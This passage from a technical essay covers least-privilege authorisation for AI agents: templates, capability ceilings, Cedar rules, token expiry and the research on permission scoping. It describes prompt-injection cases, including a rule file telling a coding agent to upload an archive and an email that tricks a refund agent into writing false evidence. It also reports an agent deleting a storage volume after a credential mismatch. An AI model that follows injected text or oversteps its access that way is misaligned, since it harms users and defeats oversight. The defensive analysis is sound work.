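| Data returned | Item, price, date and return status | Card number and other orders |
| Authority passed to sub-agents | Reading the photographs of this kettle | The refund tool |

The limits on arguments come from *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, which describes a gateway between agents and their tools sold by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. When an agent asks which tools exist, the gateway leaves out those its rules would always block.

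Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested whether hiding tools protects against prompt injection. Their simulated office had 100 tools, and the software hid risky ones, such as sending email, until a trusted step had established a fact such as the correct recipient. Seven models each completed 240 trials in which an email or file contained instructions to use a risky tool. Every model made the injected call in 25% of trials under a simpler filter that showed whatever tool the next step needed, regardless of risk, but no model made it when the software also required authorisation.

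Both figures follow largely from the design of the test. The simpler filter left the targeted tool visible in exactly 25% of trials, and the setup forced models to choose a tool wherever the provider supported that, so that filter's figure is weak evidence of how readily a model obeys an injection. The zero figure depends on the software rejecting calls to hidden tools, and Iyer and Babu show that the protection fails if the attacker's text can mark a recipient as confirmed. Hiding tools also doesn't stop an agent from using a permitted tool with the wrong arguments.

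The gateway therefore checks each call as well. Its rules are written in Cedar, a language for access policies, and either permit or forbid a request. A matching "forbid" rule overrides any "permit" rule, and the gateway refuses the request if no rule matches. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, one rule lets only a user called John process refunds. The gateway takes the username from the login token, so an agent can't pass the check by claiming to work for John.

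Limits on arguments are easy to get slightly wrong. In John's case, the requirement is refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below $500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The 90-day rule has a more serious weakness because it uses an order date that the agent supplies. An agent that gets the date wrong, or that an attacker has misled, could obtain a refund on an old order. The refund system should check the date against its own records. AWS provides software that analyses rules mathematically to find ones that allow everything or nothing, but neither of these rules has that fault.

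A permitted lookup can still return more data than the task needs. In Silverlock's nightly ledger job, a program outside the model checks the agent's finished summary, stores it and gives the agent a reference to it. The messaging tool accepts only that reference, and the summary can contain only a status and numerical totals, so the agent has no text field where it could leak account history. The shop's order lookup could similarly return a reference to the original payment, and the refund tool would accept only that reference. The agent would never see the card number and couldn't send the money to a different card.

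If the refund agent starts a sub-agent to examine photographs of the kettle, the sub-agent needs permission only to read those photographs. Without the refund tool, it can't issue a refund even if a photograph contains hidden instructions. Those instructions could still affect its report to the main agent, which does have the tool, so the main agent's refunds still need limits.

### Task templates and the capability ceiling

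Writing such a list by hand for every returned kettle would be impractical, so the shop would use one of Silverlock's task templates for all of them. A person, or a system acting on a person's standing authority, declares the template's scope, and the agent takes no part in setting it.

During a run, an agent may do only what the template, the user's permissions and the agent service's permissions all allow. Silverlock calls this limit, which is set at the start of each run, the capability ceiling. If the template allows refunds up to $500 but the clerk who starts the run may refund only $200, the ceiling is $200.

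The agent can ask for less than its ceiling, and its authority can narrow during the run, but nothing can raise the ceiling before the run ends. Renewing an expired credential repeats the original check and can't extend the run beyond its maximum length. If a tool reports that a call needs a wider scope, the harness still refuses anything above the ceiling. A human approver can allow a risky action only if it is already within the ceiling.

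This is strict because, by the time an agent asks for more access, it may have read customer messages or web pages that an attacker wrote, and the request may really be the attacker's. The template's author chose the scope before any of that text arrived.

Silverlock's design also prevents changes to a request between the check and the action. The software assembles the complete request, including the resource, arguments and recipient, then checks and executes that same copy. Otherwise an agent could pass the check with a $60 refund and then change the amount.

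### Where to enforce the limits

An organisation can enforce these limits in the harness, on the network and in the system that receives the request. The harness has the most detail about the agent's tool calls, including their arguments, but it controls only the calls that pass through it. For example, if the support agent can run scripts and finds a payment key in a file, it could write a script that contacts the payment processor directly. The harness might record only that the agent ran a script.

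Network controls can block that connection if the processor's address is not on the permitted list, even when a program started by the agent attempts it. But they usually can't read encrypted traffic, so if the agent has a legitimate reason to contact the processor, they can't distinguish a $60 refund from a $6,000 one.

The receiving system can check its own records to see whether the order exists and whether the shop has already refunded it. Microsoft advises every receiving system to check the role and scope again on each call, without relying on earlier checks. AWS argues for a single checkpoint outside the agent and the tools, because rules scattered through many tools are hard to audit. AWS sells such a checkpoint, but its argument is sound. The two approaches work well together, because the checkpoint can hold the organisation's general rules while each receiving system checks the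 facts in its own records.

Silverlock calls for the harness and the network to fail independently, so that if an agent exploits a bug in one, the other still restricts it. They can't be fully independent, because both depend on the same task policy. If the shared system that supplies the policy fails, both should refuse requests.

### From OAuth scopes to single operations

A $500 limit would still let the agent refund $499 for a $60 kettle. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap as the difference between an operator, such as "transfer", and an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". An OAuth scope normally covers an operator. A user who wants an agent to pay Bob $100 therefore has to let it make transfers in general, and the bank never learns which transfer the user intended.

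*RFC 9396*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, defines Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for more specific permissions. An OAuth scope is enough for reading a user's profile, but it can't express a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. The extension adds a structured field called `authorization_details`, which in one example contains a payment of 123.50 euros and the merchant's name and account number. The authorisation server asks the user to consent to those details, and the server and the bank enforce them together. The server must reject any request that contains a type or field it doesn't recognise.

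An entry with several values permits every combination of them, as in the ledger record, so different permissions need separate entries. A harder problem is that the standard has no general way to tell whether one request covers more access than another, because "write" may include "read" at one service but not at another. An organisation that wants to intersect a template with a user's permissions has to define the comparison for each service.

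The extension also needs exact values in advance, which sometimes aren't known yet. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account, provided the balance is over $1,000. The amount is unknown until Citi reports the balance. The agent could ask the user to approve the payment then, but asking at every step of every task would soon lead users to approve without reading.

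Sharma and colleagues, whose team includes a Microsoft researcher, propose a system called PAuth that treats the task itself as the authorisation. It would handle the Citi payment as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
2. Chase uses its own language model to translate the text into a short program in a restricted language.
3. Conventional software extracts from that program the one call Chase should expect, which is a payment to Citi of a quarter of the balance if the balance exceeds $1,000. Sharma and colleagues call this a slice.
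4. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure along with a record of where it came from, so the agent can't alter either.
5. Chase checks the signature, does the arithmetic and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent requests $301, or a different recipient, Chase asks the user.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. After they reworded the tasks to make every detail explicit, PAuth let all 100 through and stopped all 634 calls. With the original wording, 71 tasks went through without a question to the user. The other 29 were vague; one, for example, was a request to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels".

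The result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers designed the departures themselves and an exact comparison with a correct rule will catch almost any call that differs from it. Translating the task into a correct rule is the difficult part. In one task, the user wants to refund a payment of 10.00 that a friend has just sent. The resulting rule selects the first incoming payment of that amount among the ten most recent transactions, so if two people had each sent 10.00, the check could approve a refund to the wrong one. Stopping a call also means asking the user, who may give the wrong answer. PAuth also reduces privacy, because each company involved sees the text of the whole task.

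### Permissions that are dangerous together

Even a precise list can permit more in total than anyone intended. For example, a rule that allows refunds under $500 also allows 200 refunds of $499, which comes to $99,800. Cedar evaluates each request without a record of earlier ones, so the shop would need another system to keep a running total. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, support tickets and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk, but together they let the agent combine information and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such combined effects, or "aggregation bounds", among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

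Dangerous combinations can also involve more than one agent. Suppose the refund agent can pay a customer only after an approval agent has read its case notes, checked the finance ledger and agreed. The refund agent is then writing the evidence for its own request, even though giving payment and approval to separate agents appears to satisfy separation of duties, the rule that whoever prepares a change may not also approve it. If a customer's email tricks the refund agent into noting that the warehouse has received the kettle, the approval agent may well agree to the refund.

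Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a method for finding such pairs. It begins by arranging the company's resources in a tree, with the company at the top and divisions, departments and individual resources below. The distance between two resources depends on the smallest unit that contains both. If that unit is D levels below the top, the distance is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

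where F is a number from 1 to 2 that increases with the sensitivity of the data. Suppose the case notes belong to customer service and the ledger to finance, and both departments are in the same division. Then D is 1, and with F at 1.75 the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219. Parisel calls this a "blast radius", although it measures how far apart two resources are in the organisation, whereas the term usually refers to the damage a credential could do.

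The method then works out which agents can influence which. One agent influences another if it can either write something the other reads or exchange messages with it, and the largest distance between the resources involved reaches a threshold that the security team chooses. At the threshold in Parisel's example, also about 0.219, the refund agent influences the approval agent. The team also sets a limit on the distance between any two resources that an agent can reach, either directly or through agents it influences. With Parisel's limit of 0.5, both agents are within the limit.

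Parisel's last step is to search for three dangerous patterns:

- An agent influences another agent and also controls an approval that gives it access.
- An agent influences the agent that approves its own access.
- Influence between agents connects parts of the company that are supposed to stay separate.

The refund agent influences its own approver, so the method flags the pair even though each agent is within its budget. Parisel's example includes a pair with the same structure and outcome. The shop could fix this by having the approval agent read the warehouse's records instead of the refund agent's notes.

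The distances are the weakest part of the theory, because they depend on the organisation chart. If the notes and the ledger belonged to the same department, D would be 2 and the distance about 0.055. That is below the threshold, so the method would miss the pair, even though the false note would work just as well. Parisel acknowledges other limits, including that the model assigns zero distance between reading a record and deleting it, and that it ignores the order of events. The only evidence is a worked example, and the method has not been tried on a real company's agents. But the patterns are useful without the distances, since a security team can go through its approvals and check who can write the evidence behind each one.

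### Needs that nobody can list in advance

A common objection to enumerated grants is that agents are useful because they work out for themselves how to do a task, so nobody can list everything they will need. AWS partly agrees, saying that a completely fixed workflow defeats the purpose of using a language model because the result is a traditional application with a language-model interface.

A template can limit what the agent may use and still let it choose the steps. The refund agent can read the complaint before or after checking the order, ask for another photograph, or conclude that the customer isn't owed anything. A shop that has handled thousands of returns can predict most of the access the agent will need.

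A template can't predict everything an agent will need. Suppose the agent discovers that the payment processor charged the customer twice, but its template doesn't cover the processor's records. In Silverlock's model, neither the agent nor an approver can add access to them during the current run. Somebody has to authorise a new task, perhaps from a template for payment disputes, which runs in a separate environment with its own ceiling on permissions. The first run's findings can go into the new task as input, with at least the same restrictions on confidential data. This causes delay and some repeated work, but instructions hidden in those findings can't raise the new ceiling.

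If tasks fail because the system keeps refusing the same request, the owner of the template can widen it for future runs. Silverlock warns that repetition alone is a poor reason to do so, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. Software can help draft the list from the task or from records of earlier work.

Templates work less well for a day of open-ended software engineering. A template for the whole day would have to be so broad that it resembled a role, while a narrow one would keep interrupting the work. Splitting the day into shorter tasks helps only if someone can predict what those tasks will be.

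## Working out the smallest sufficient grant

An enumerated grant works only if somebody can say what the task needs. Whoever writes the list can over-grant, by giving the agent a permission its task does not need, or under-grant, by withholding one it does need. For example, an agent that has to correct the dates in a spreadsheet of invoices must be able to read the spreadsheet and write to it. If its grant lets it read the spreadsheet and the payroll folder but write to neither, the payroll access is an over-grant and the missing permission to write to the spreadsheet is an under-grant.

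Researchers often score such lists by precision, the share of granted permissions that the task needs, and recall, the share of needed permissions that the list grants. Over-grants lower precision and under-grants lower recall. In the spreadsheet example, both are 50%.

People correct under-grants sooner than over-grants because only under-grants stop work. Silverlock adds that policy owners may over-grant to avoid support tickets. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's finding that accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and another count in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed.

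### Tasks with more than one smallest grant

A task may have more than one correct list. One grant is clearly smaller than another if the larger one permits everything the smaller one does and more. But two grants can each be enough for a task even when neither contains the other.

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives the example of reading project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One permission that allows this covers 286 operations across 10 services, including ways to change data in BigQuery. Another is read-only but covers 565 operations across 27 services. Neither contains a smaller available grant that would do the job. An organisation worried about damage would choose the second, and one worried about leaks might choose the first.

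Xu generated tasks from the groupings in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish, then checked whether each task had a single smallest grant. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office and directory services, had none, compared with 3.2% for Google. These rates apply only to the generated tasks, and nobody knows how often working agents meet a task with no single smallest grant.

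Microsoft also rates its permissions from 1 to 4 by privilege, but the ratings seldom identify the smallest sufficient one. For example, an agent that has to list and create OAuth permission grants could use a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) or one that reaches 11, and Microsoft rates both at 4.

Xu then offered six frontier models a choice of sufficient grants, and the models picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures, which count operations, writes, services reached and administrative functions. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. That makes sense for pairs like the BigQuery one, where the choice depends on which risk the owner minds more.

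### Lists written by users and by models

The user knows what the task is for, and so might be well placed to write the list. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Before a simulated day of agent activity, one group wrote standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

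Participants who set standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent made a request. They then blocked over-reach at a rate 20.1 percentage points lower than participants who had no standing rules and judged every action separately.

Choosing "ask" was sensible because, in three of the four categories, the day's actions included some that the task required and some outside it. "Never" would have blocked legitimate work, and "allow" would have permitted over-reach. Narrower categories would have made correct rules possible, but writing them would have required more knowledge of the agent's tools than most users have.

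*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, a paper from May 2026, introduced AuthBench to test whether models can write the list of permissions a task needs. The benchmark has 120 tasks set in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The model reads the task, inspects the environment and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the reference permissions, and programs check whether the model's policy allows the task to succeed and whether it allows an attack to succeed.

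Frontier models often left out permissions that the chain of commands required and, in the same policy, added access that was unused or sensitive. A developer can't correct such a policy just by asking for a little more or a little less access, because it might omit a library the program needs while including the user's private keys. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) takes the result as evidence that authority can't be set on a single scale from strict to loose.

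Giving the models more time to reason did not help. Each model just made its usual mistake more consistently, writing either broad policies that exposed sensitive files or tight ones that broke the task.

In the proposed remedy, the model first simulates the task from start to finish and lists everything the steps might touch. It then checks whether the task supports each entry and whether the file is sensitive. This raised success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8% for models that had granted too little access, and it made attacks less successful against every model tested. A plausible explanation is that finding every necessary file and rejecting every unnecessary one are different jobs, which the models did badly in a single pass.

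*MetaPermit* (2026) divides the judgement further and applies it to single requests instead of whole lists. A model answers five narrow questions, including whether the task needs this tool and whether the inputs match the user's goal. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a decision. Separating those two questions matters because an agent may legitimately need to send an email but have copied the recipient's address from an attacker's web page.

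### Predicting permissions from the task description

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, used a classifier, a small model that labels text, to work out which permissions a task needs. The dataset contains 600 tasks in an invented company with six departments. Each task is listed with the minimum set it needs from 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

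The classifier reads the task description before the agent starts. The agent receives a permission only if its department's role allows it and the classifier predicts that the task needs it. Fixed rules then remove dangerous combinations of permissions, such as database access together with the ability to send web requests.

Noyan measures how much exposure each layer removes, weighting permissions by risk. A high-risk permission counts 3 points, a medium-risk one 2 and a low-risk one 1. The company has four, eight and three of these, so an agent with every permission holds

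4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31 points

Suppose a task needs one permission of each kind, worth 6 points in total. A perfect grant removes the other 25 points, or 80.6% of the exposure. If the classifier adds an unneeded medium-risk permission, the grant removes only 23 points, or 74.2%. If it instead withholds the high-risk permission the task needs, the grant removes 28 points, or 90.3%, but the task fails.

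By this measure, role limits alone removed 27.9% of the exposure, and role limits with the classifier removed 84.4%. Both figures are relative to an agent with every permission, which is a weak baseline because most organisations would at least assign the agent a role. The classifier still removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained after role limits.

But under-grants improve the score on this measure, as the example shows, so readers also need to know how many tasks lost something they needed. The classifier under-granted on 21% of tasks, or 23% once the role limits also applied. Noyan had set a standard of less than 10% before running the experiments. Surapani and colleagues argue that least-privilege systems in general should be judged on false denials and the burden on users as well as on the attacks they prevent.

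An operator can trade one error for the other by changing how confident the classifier must be before it grants a permission. Noyan tried several settings and compared the classifier with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six worked examples. In the table, "Excess" is the average number of unneeded risk points granted per task.

| Confidence required (high / medium / low risk) | Classifier: excess | Classifier: tasks under-granted | Haiku: excess | Haiku: tasks under-granted |
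|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.42 | 27% | 0.67 | 22% |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.53 | 21% | 0.91 | 14% |
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.97 | 16% | 2.88 | 10% |

No setting of either model met the standard, which also required a precision of at least 0.90. A fifth of tasks would therefore stop or send somebody a request for more access. That would be a nuisance in a busy office, but a company could start by having the classifier only log its predictions.

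Some over-granting happens because the permissions are too broad. Permission to read databases alone accounted for 34% of the weighted over-granting, because it covers both harmless and sensitive records and a classifier can't grant access to only one kind. Noyan suggests splitting the permission by the sensitivity of the data. Using a fixed list of permitted cases for the difficult decision about external email cut under-granting from 21% to 18%.

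The fixed rules against dangerous combinations added nothing while the classifier was working. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in the three departments they affected. A role often includes both halves of a forbidden pair, so the rules took away one half even from tasks that would never have used the other.

All 600 tasks are synthetic, and none was written to deceive the classifier. An attacker who can alter the task description can cause the classifier to grant more access than the task needs, and Noyan has not yet tested how easy this is.

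### Removing one permission at a time

A more direct way to find out whether a task needs a permission is to remove the permission and see what happens. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for coding agents. These agents read files of project instructions, called rules, and an attacker can hide a request in one of these files.

In the running example, a developer asks the agent to rename the function `calculateTotal` to `calculate_total`. The rule file tells the agent to upload an archive to another computer first. The test proceeds as follows:

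1. A language model translates the rule file into a list of requested permissions. The upload needs three: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the other computer.
2. The agent does the task with all three permissions, inside a sandbox that isolates it from the rest of the machine.
3. The agent does the task again from the same starting state with one permission removed. The instruction to upload stays in the file. The system repeats this for each permission.
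4. Fixed tests check the finished program after every run. If the program passes both with and without a permission, the task did not need it.

This takes *n* + 1 runs for *n* permissions, so four in the example. With the 15 permissions in Noyan's company it would take 16 runs, while trying every combination would take 2^15, or 32,768.

The saving has a drawback, because permissions that can each be removed alone can't always be removed together. Suppose a grant includes two editing tools, either of which can rename the function. The task succeeds when either tool is removed alone, so the test marks both as unnecessary, but removing both would make the task impossible. Anyone using the method to shorten a grant has to run the task again with all the proposed removals together.

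Removing an entry may also change nothing. If the agent has separate permissions to read a file and the folder that contains it, deleting the file permission leaves the file readable. Aletheia therefore checks that the restricted sandbox allows less before drawing a conclusion.

If an agent completes a task without a permission, the task doesn't require it. But a failed run doesn't prove that the permission is necessary, since the agent may have chosen a bad plan or run out of time.

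Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rule files and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. Every run used the same renaming task, which needs hardly any access beyond editing one file, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence about harder tasks, where an attacker's request may resemble something the work requires. The conclusion that a permission is unnecessary also depends on the tests covering everything the task is for. If a nightly job uses a backup server only when the main one is down, permission to reach the backup will look unnecessary in tests run while the main server is up.

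### Training agents to use less authority

Developers can also train an agent to get by with less. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, did this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Software outside the model scores each action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, breadth of effect and lasting changes. Each task has a reviewed limit on every dimension. If *z* is the highest score the agent reaches on a dimension and *r* is the limit, the excess is

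max(*z* − *r*, 0)

so an agent gains nothing by staying far below the limit. For a task that asks the agent to read a bug report and suggest a patch, reading the report is within the limits and writing to the file is excess. The model earns reward for completing tasks with proper evidence and loses it for excess, including attempts that the environment blocks.

Tu and Tu trained the model on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. The share of runs that completed the task without excess authority rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, while the share that completed it with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Most of the improvement came from finishing more tasks, since the drop in excess authority can account for at most 109 of the 988 additional runs that succeeded without it. They trained three copies of the model and reported in full on the best, which scored 97.63% on a smaller test where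 the other two scored about 86%.

The restraint transferred poorly to unfamiliar work. A separate benchmark, ToolPrivBench, tests whether agents switch to a more powerful tool when a weaker, sufficient one fails temporarily. The untrained model used a more powerful tool than it needed in 45.2% of scenarios, and the trained model did so in 45.0%. A prompt about privilege lowered these rates to 41.2% and 37.9%. After the trained model received 400 more training steps, half of them on tasks in the style of ToolPrivBench, its rate fell to 38.05% without the prompt and 26.65% with it. Tu and Tu conclude that such training complements permission checks and sandboxes but does not replace them.

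An agent that starts sub-agents has to write grants for them as well as work within its own. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) explains that this is hard to learn from examples because the record of a successful run shows which files a sub-agent opened, but not which ones it needed. The researchers instead used skills, which are packages of written instructions for a kind of job that state the tools and files each step requires. They generated tasks from skills, had a stronger model carry them out, and trained on 2,871 runs that passed an automated check.

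For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the precision of file permissions given to sub-agents rose from 35.4% to 59.5%, and that of tool permissions from 59.9% to 73.3%. Task completion rose from 45.0% to 56.6%. Two versions of the model trained on the same amount of ordinary agent data had lower file-permission precision than the untrained model, at 22.4% and 24.1%. Training on examples chosen only because the work succeeded can evidently make a model grant access more freely. Even the best version gave its sub-agents a good deal of access they didn't need.

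### What stricter policies cost

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested how restrictions affect agents' work by running 12 coding agents on 89 terminal tasks under three policies. The first had no restrictions. The second took away administrator rights. The third also limited the agents to an approved list of internet addresses and let them write only in certain folders. The researchers did not describe the policies to the agents, which discovered each limit when a command failed.

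Under the strictest policy, every agent succeeded less often and cost more to run, but the sizes of these changes varied. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, while its costs rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its costs rose by 167.3%. A company that chose an agent based on its scores in unrestricted tests could easily choose the wrong one for its own network.

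Seven of the tasks were impossible under the strictest policy because they required something it prohibited. On the remaining 82, the outcomes across all agents were:

| Outcome | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

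Most of the loss came from removing administrator rights. Agents rarely gave up when blocked, and instead kept trying until time ran out or delivered something that failed the tests. Davidovich and colleagues ran one agent 100 times under the strictest policy on each of two tasks and read the records. They attributed nearly all the extra cost to workarounds, such as building a tool from source code when the agent couldn't install it. On one task the success rate stayed at 84%, but the typical run cost 2.9 times as much.

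Building a tool from source is a harmless response to a refusal. But the PocketOS agent deleted a storage volume after it hit a credential mismatch. Granting too little access can therefore lead an agent to overreach if it can find another credential.

The extra failures were also predictable. Before looking at the agents' results, Davidovich and colleagues replayed the benchmark's reference solution for each task under the strictest policy. For 50 tasks the reference solution still worked, and the agents' success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For 32 tasks it broke and the researchers had to write a new one. On those tasks the agents' success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. An organisation that has a known way of doing a job can run it under a proposed grant first, which is an easy way to check whether the grant is too narrow. Aletheia's method checks for grants that are too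 broad.

These figures probably overstate how much a well-fitted grant would hinder an agent. The researchers applied the same policy to every task and deliberately left out 21 internet domains that the reference solutions used. Someone writing a template for one of those tasks would have included the domains it needed. The experiment also did not measure how much the restrictions improved safety.

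### Revising grants from past use

The first version of a grant will be wrong in places, and records of actual runs can help correct it. Silverlock's design includes a Grant Review Loop that compares each task template with its logs. If a permission goes unused across many successful runs, the system proposes removing it. If the system keeps refusing a request, it may propose widening the template, but only when the refusals coincide with failed work and both the task's definition and the resource's owner support the change. A policy owner decides whether to accept each proposal.

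"Many" can be a large number. If a task needs a permission in a fraction *q* of its runs, and runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all pass without using it is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

A permission needed on average once in 200 runs has a 61% chance of going unused in 100 runs. That chance falls to 5% after about 600 runs, which for a nightly job is more than a year and a half. Silverlock notes that an unused permission may cover a rare recovery path, so the owner should find out why it was granted before removing it.

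Repeated refusals are weak evidence that an agent needs more access, even when no attacker is involved. Data from Davidovich and colleagues suggest that honest agents produce many of them. Runs that met a blocked internet address recorded 10.5 such refusals on average, mostly because the agent kept trying, so a count of refusals partly measures how often the agent retries. Five tasks accounted for half of all refusals. Even on the 50 tasks whose reference solutions still worked, agents met at least one refusal in 14.4% of runs, with almost no loss of success.

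Logs that mix different tasks can also make an over-grant look justified. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a user connects a coding assistant to GitHub with an old-style token that makes about 40 tools available, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository needs two read-only tools. The next task, fixing a failing build, requires writing code. Someone reviewing the assistant's whole history would keep write access for both tasks because the assistant uses it, whereas reviewing each template separately would lead them to remove it from the first.

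Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with a small baseline of permissions and draw on a budget for extra ones, within limits its owner has set. Reading might carry a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. Permissions use more of the budget as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, private data and an outside channel, and the system refuses the request that would complete it. Because the agent can see how much each permission would use while it is planning, it can choose a route that needs less authority. If legitimate requests for the same permission persist, the owner considers adding it to the baseline. Nobody has yet tested whether agents would change their plans in response to these budget charges.

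## Time limits and revocation at handover

Even a grant limited to what a task requires becomes excessive when the task ends. If the ledger agent can still read the ledgers at noon, ten hours after its nightly comparison, the permission serves no legitimate purpose, and a person or program could misuse it.

Standing access is permission that an agent holds whether or not its current task needs it. Just-in-time access is granted only when a task needs it, and it ends by expiry or revocation. Expiry happens at a time fixed in advance, so nobody has to remember to withdraw the permission. Revocation happens when someone decides to withdraw it sooner, for example because the task finished early or the credential was stolen.

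An agent can keep the same identity when its temporary permissions expire. Under the stable identity Microsoft recommends, an agent has a minimal baseline role, gains privileges for a particular workflow, and returns to the baseline automatically when the workflow ends. The identity can remain because it can do little harm without permissions, but an unused permission is a risk for as long as it lasts. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

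### The life of a short-lived credential

The credential for one run of the ledger job goes through six steps:

1. Request. The harness asks for access to the ledgers, but it needs some credential to prove who is asking. Surapani and colleagues solve this with a separate bootstrap identity, which proves only which program is running. The system issues authority to act after it has checked the user, the policy and the proposed call. A thief can't read the ledgers with the bootstrap identity alone.
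2. Exchange. The harness sends its broad service token to the authorisation server and receives one that works only for the ledgers. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define this step. The reply can state the new token's lifetime in seconds, such as 1,800 for half an hour, and one of their examples lasts only 60. The broad token never reaches the database, so a leak there can't expose it.
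3. Binding. An ordinary token works for anyone who presents it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe how to tie a token to a pair of cryptographic keys. The server links the token to the public key, and the harness keeps the private key. Someone who finds the token in a log file can't use it without the private key.
4. Use. The harness signs a short proof for each request, covering the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The database checks the signature. An attacker who copies the proof can't use it at a different address, and it soon becomes too old to use at all.
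5. Renewal. If the task needs more time, the harness can obtain another token, often by presenting a refresh token, which is a longer-lasting credential for getting new access tokens. The maximum run length in Silverlock's design stops a series of short tokens from turning into standing access.
6. Expiry. The database refuses the token from then on, including any copies that everyone has forgotten.

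Binding a token to a key protects against theft of the token but not misuse of the harness. Fett and colleagues treat malicious code running inside the client program as out of scope, because such code can sign proofs with the real key. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, so the same proof would be valid for a $60 or a $6,000 refund request sent to the same address.

Jones and colleagues expect that a server will not usually issue a refresh token when it exchanges one temporary credential for another. It may issue one when the program needs access after the original credential has ended, for example because no user is present. Many agents fit this exception because they work overnight or unattended.

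### What expiry reduces

Exposure can be measured by multiplying the risk weight *w* of each permission by the number of hours *h* that the agent holds it, and adding the results:

*E* = Σ (*w* × *h*)

Suppose an agent does four half-hour jobs a month and holds one high-risk, one medium-risk and one low-risk permission, worth 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points on Noyan's scale. A permanent token has an exposure over 30 days of

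6 × 720 = 4,320 point-hours

Four half-hour grants with the same permissions have an exposure of

4 × 6 × 0.5 = 12 point-hours

If three of the jobs need only the low-risk permission, the total falls to 4.5. In this example, the time limit removes far more exposure than the shorter list of permissions does. Half an hour is a realistic lifetime, since AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes for agents.

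The calculation treats every hour as equally dangerous, which is reasonable for a credential that could be stolen at any time but wrong for the agent's own mistakes. An agent oversteps while it is working, when it has the permission whether or not the grant expires later, so expiry mainly protects against leftover and stolen credentials. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and a half-hour grant leaves time for 200 actions of that length.

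Okta, which sells identity software, describes an August 2025 breach at Salesloft Drift, a marketing product that connects a chat agent to customers' systems. Attackers stole OAuth tokens from Drift and used them to reach data at more than 700 organisations. Many of the tokens were months old and still worked. Okta also cites an OWASP figure that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after anyone needs them. A forgotten token worth 6 points would add 6,768 point-hours over those 47 days.

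Okta blames the Drift breach on long-lived tokens, but it does not separate abandoned connections from those customers were still using. For a connection in use, short-lived access tokens would have helped less if the attackers had also taken the refresh tokens. Binding the tokens to private keys would have stopped the attackers only if they couldn't reach the keys, and they had already entered Drift's cloud environment.

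An organisation can also limit the number of actions an agent takes. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that time limits work poorly for fast agents and suggests credentials that permit a fixed number of operations. An agent with a token for 20 edits can make only 20, however fast it works. A limit on the number of actions doesn't help when one action is enough to cause the damage, as it was at PocketOS.

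### Long tasks

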